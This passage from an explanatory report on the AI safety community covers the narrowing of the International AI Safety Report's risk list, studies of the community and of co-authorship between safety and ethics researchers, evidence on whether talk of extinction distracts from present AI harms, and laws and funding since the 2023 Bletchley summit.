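| Effects on society | Jobs; the gap between countries in AI research; concentrated markets; the environment; privacy; copyright | Jobs; human autonomy |

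The second edition of the International AI Safety Report covers eight risks, down from thirteen in the first, and no longer has headings for bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. It concentrates on risks that emerge at the frontier of AI's abilities. The choice of the word "frontier" for the two-day Bletchley Park summit in 2023 therefore still determined what an international panel would study more than two years later.

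Even so, most of the shorter list is not about extinction. Only loss of control directly concerns a superintelligence, and people already suffer from AI-assisted fraud and unreliable chatbots. Bengio's team cites Good's 1965 paper on the ultraintelligent machine, but also an article that treats talk of existential risk as hype.

### Careers, forecasts, papers and prizes

The people worried about superintelligence were well organised by the time of the summit. Ahmed and colleagues examined how they work in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They describe an "epistemic community", meaning a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. This one grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time, and longtermism, the view that the distant future matters enormously. Princeton CITP, the technology policy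 centre where Ahmed and colleagues worked on the study, lists four activities that sustain the community. Here is how each can spread an idea:

- Careers advice and online forums. The advice group 80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. A computing student who follows its advice may join a forum, meet researchers there and later work with them.
- Forecasting. A forecast turns a vague fear into a number that politicians can repeat. At one of Senator Chuck Schumer's meetings on AI, he went round the room asking for everyone's p(doom).
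- Research papers. Members often post their work on forums, where others can read it and reply within hours.
- Prizes. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its estimates of AI's dangers. Even sceptics who entered had to spend time on the fund's questions.

The Future Fund belonged to the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, and its money prompted the study. Ahmed told Hendrix that some of the money paid for computer science professors to take a term off from teaching, and that recipients could think of it as just another grant without asking about the ideas behind it. In 2022 Ahmed asked the other researchers why the study would have been worth doing if the community had dissolved a year later. Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed that November, but the community kept growing.

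In the same interview, Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue containing the study, said that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. If he is right, the fellowships may have mattered more than any headline, because a fellow can help write a senator's questions for a hearing.

Ahmed and colleagues explain how the AI safety community's ideas could reach officials, but they don't measure how often those ideas changed an official's decision. They also chose not to study AI ethics in the same depth. That field has its own conferences, foundations and links to government, so without comparing the two, we can't tell whether AI safety is unusually good at reaching officials or about as good as other ambitious fields.

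A common worry is that such a close community will stop noticing its own mistakes. Because the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that researchers document their claims so that outsiders can check them. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, sees a more varied group, with members from many countries and professions. Frazier credits the group with shaping public debate, but not with slowing AI down.

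### Two fields that seldom write together

The community has had less success in academic journals, partly because many of its members haven't tried. David Krueger asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, they said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or were too busy.

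Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large databases in September 2024 for peer-reviewed articles in English that were mainly about existential risk and AI, and found 81. Their search would have missed papers that use other words for the danger, but 81 is still few for a subject already discussed at summits and in parliaments.

Work on AI safety in the broader sense is much more common. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 AI safety terms and 102 AI ethics terms, then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers. Of the 6,442 that remained, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms and 609 both, so safety research had not displaced ethics research, at least at these conferences.

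However, the two groups rarely wrote together. Roytburg and Miller measured homophily, the tendency to work with similar people, in a network that links authors who have written a paper together. They found that 83.1% of links joined authors from the same field. The figure was 73.5% for links involving a safety researcher and 68.2% for links involving an ethics researcher.

The overall figure is higher than the figure for either field because a link between the fields counts against both fields, but only once in the overall figure. Out of 1,000 links, about 469 would be within safety, 362 within ethics and 169 between the two. If the same authors had picked partners without regard to field, a little over half the links would have stayed within one field, compared with the actual 83.1%.

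It probably exaggerates the divide, though. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors by the terms in their papers, so co-authors, who share a paper's terms, tend to get the same label automatically. Also, 51% of the authors in the network had used terms from both fields. The three percentages fit together exactly when every linked author is treated as either safety or ethics, which suggests that the calculation left out these mixed authors or assigned each of them to one side.

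To find the people who connect the fields, Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58% of these chains, and the top 5% were on 88%. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields is fragile because it depends on so few people.

But when they shuffled the labels at random, the top 1% were still on 53% of the chains and the top 5% on 86%. So nearly all the concentration arises because a few people in any research network write with a great many others. In the real network, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling, which is better evidence of separation.

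Roytburg and Miller think the divide has spread to policy, and complain that international reports on AI safety largely neglect bias. They cite the 2025 edition of Bengio's report, but that edition had a section on bias, and the complaint fits the 2026 edition better.

### Five checks on the distraction hypothesis

In December 2023 a writer on an online forum complained that people kept asserting or denying the distraction hypothesis without looking for evidence. The writer, who worked in AI governance and was closer to the people worried about extinction than to those in AI ethics, checked how much attention present harms had received since extinction became big news that spring.

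The writer first checked policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and members of Congress had introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections. The writer counted the Bletchley roundtables as evidence for distraction, but gave them less weight than the order because an international summit naturally favours global dangers.

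The second was Google searches. The writer estimated how interest in existential risk affected searches for 14 topics, people and organisations connected with present harms, after allowing for general interest in AI. Interest in existential risk seemed to raise searches for Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, and lower searches for copyright and "AI ethics". For the other ten, the effect could easily have been zero. This is weak evidence, as the writer admitted, because many other things affect what people search for, and most searches about copyright have nothing to do with AI.

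Third, well-known critics such as Bender and Arvind Narayanan gained Twitter followers faster during and after the wave of extinction stories. Worrying about one AI risk may have led people to worry about others. It may also be that public quarrels attract followers, or that ChatGPT had made everyone who wrote about AI more popular.

Fourth, foundations gave grants. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. On the summit's first day, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

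The last was a comparison with environmentalism. Few people complain that climate change distracts from air pollution, although polluted air contributes to about one death in ten. The writer doubted that the comparison proved much, because most environmentalists take both problems seriously, while many critics of the warnings about human extinction from AI don't believe in that danger at all.

The executive order and the grants are the strongest evidence because they record decisions. They rule out a sudden collapse in support for work on present harms, but they can't show whether that work would have received more support if nobody had mentioned extinction. A few months was also too short for most foundations to change course.

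### Laws and budgets since Bletchley

Bareis and colleagues argue that the story of catastrophic AI is already shaping policy. They point to Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who repeated the extinction statement to the European Parliament in September 2023. They also cite Bengio's appointment to help lead work on a European code of practice, and California's 2024 bill on AI catastrophes, which the Center for AI Safety helped to draft. But the bill was vetoed, and these examples show influence over what politicians discuss more than over what the law requires.

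They also suggest that Vice President Vance's ties to investors such as Marc Andreessen helped bring existential risk into American policymaking. This is hard to believe, because Vance told the Paris summit that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety, and Andreessen compares the campaign against AI risk to Prohibition.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets extra duties for the most capable models, but much of it concerns uses such as hiring, credit and policing. In the United States, both kinds of law passed in 2025. In May, Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and required websites, from May 2026, to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. California passed its law on safety plans and another on companion chatbots. In December, New York followed with its own law on safety plans for the most advanced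 models.

Laws against discrimination by AI did worse. Colorado passed one in 2024 for AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending, but postponed it in August 2025, before it took effect. In November the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses. In both cases the pressure came mainly from businesses and politicians who thought the rules too burdensome. Many of them also opposed rules about catastrophes, so distraction by catastrophic risks is a poor explanation for either decision. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI when he returned to office, less than 15 months after it was signed, which ended both the parts on bias and the parts on dangerous models.

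The bills that most directly address the campaigners' fears, such as the AI Kill Switch Act and the Sanders bill on superintelligence, were introduced in Congress only in 2026. A member of Congress can introduce a bill without anyone else's support, so these bills are better evidence of what politicians will now discuss than of what they will require by law.

Government money has shifted more clearly towards research on frontier AI. In July 2025, five months after it dropped bias from its remit, Britain's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research with several partners. In this case bias and alignment did compete, because the same institute had been responsible for both.

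Private donors have funded work on both superintelligence and present harms. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for AI that could transform the world. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced $500 million over five years for Humanity AI, a programme covering democracy, education, culture, work and security. Each commitment comes to roughly $100 million a year, though not all of Humanity AI's money will go to present harms, and Coefficient Giving is only one of the funders worried about superintelligence.

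Both sums are small compared with what the companies spend. According to Transformer, training one leading model in 2025 took hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing.
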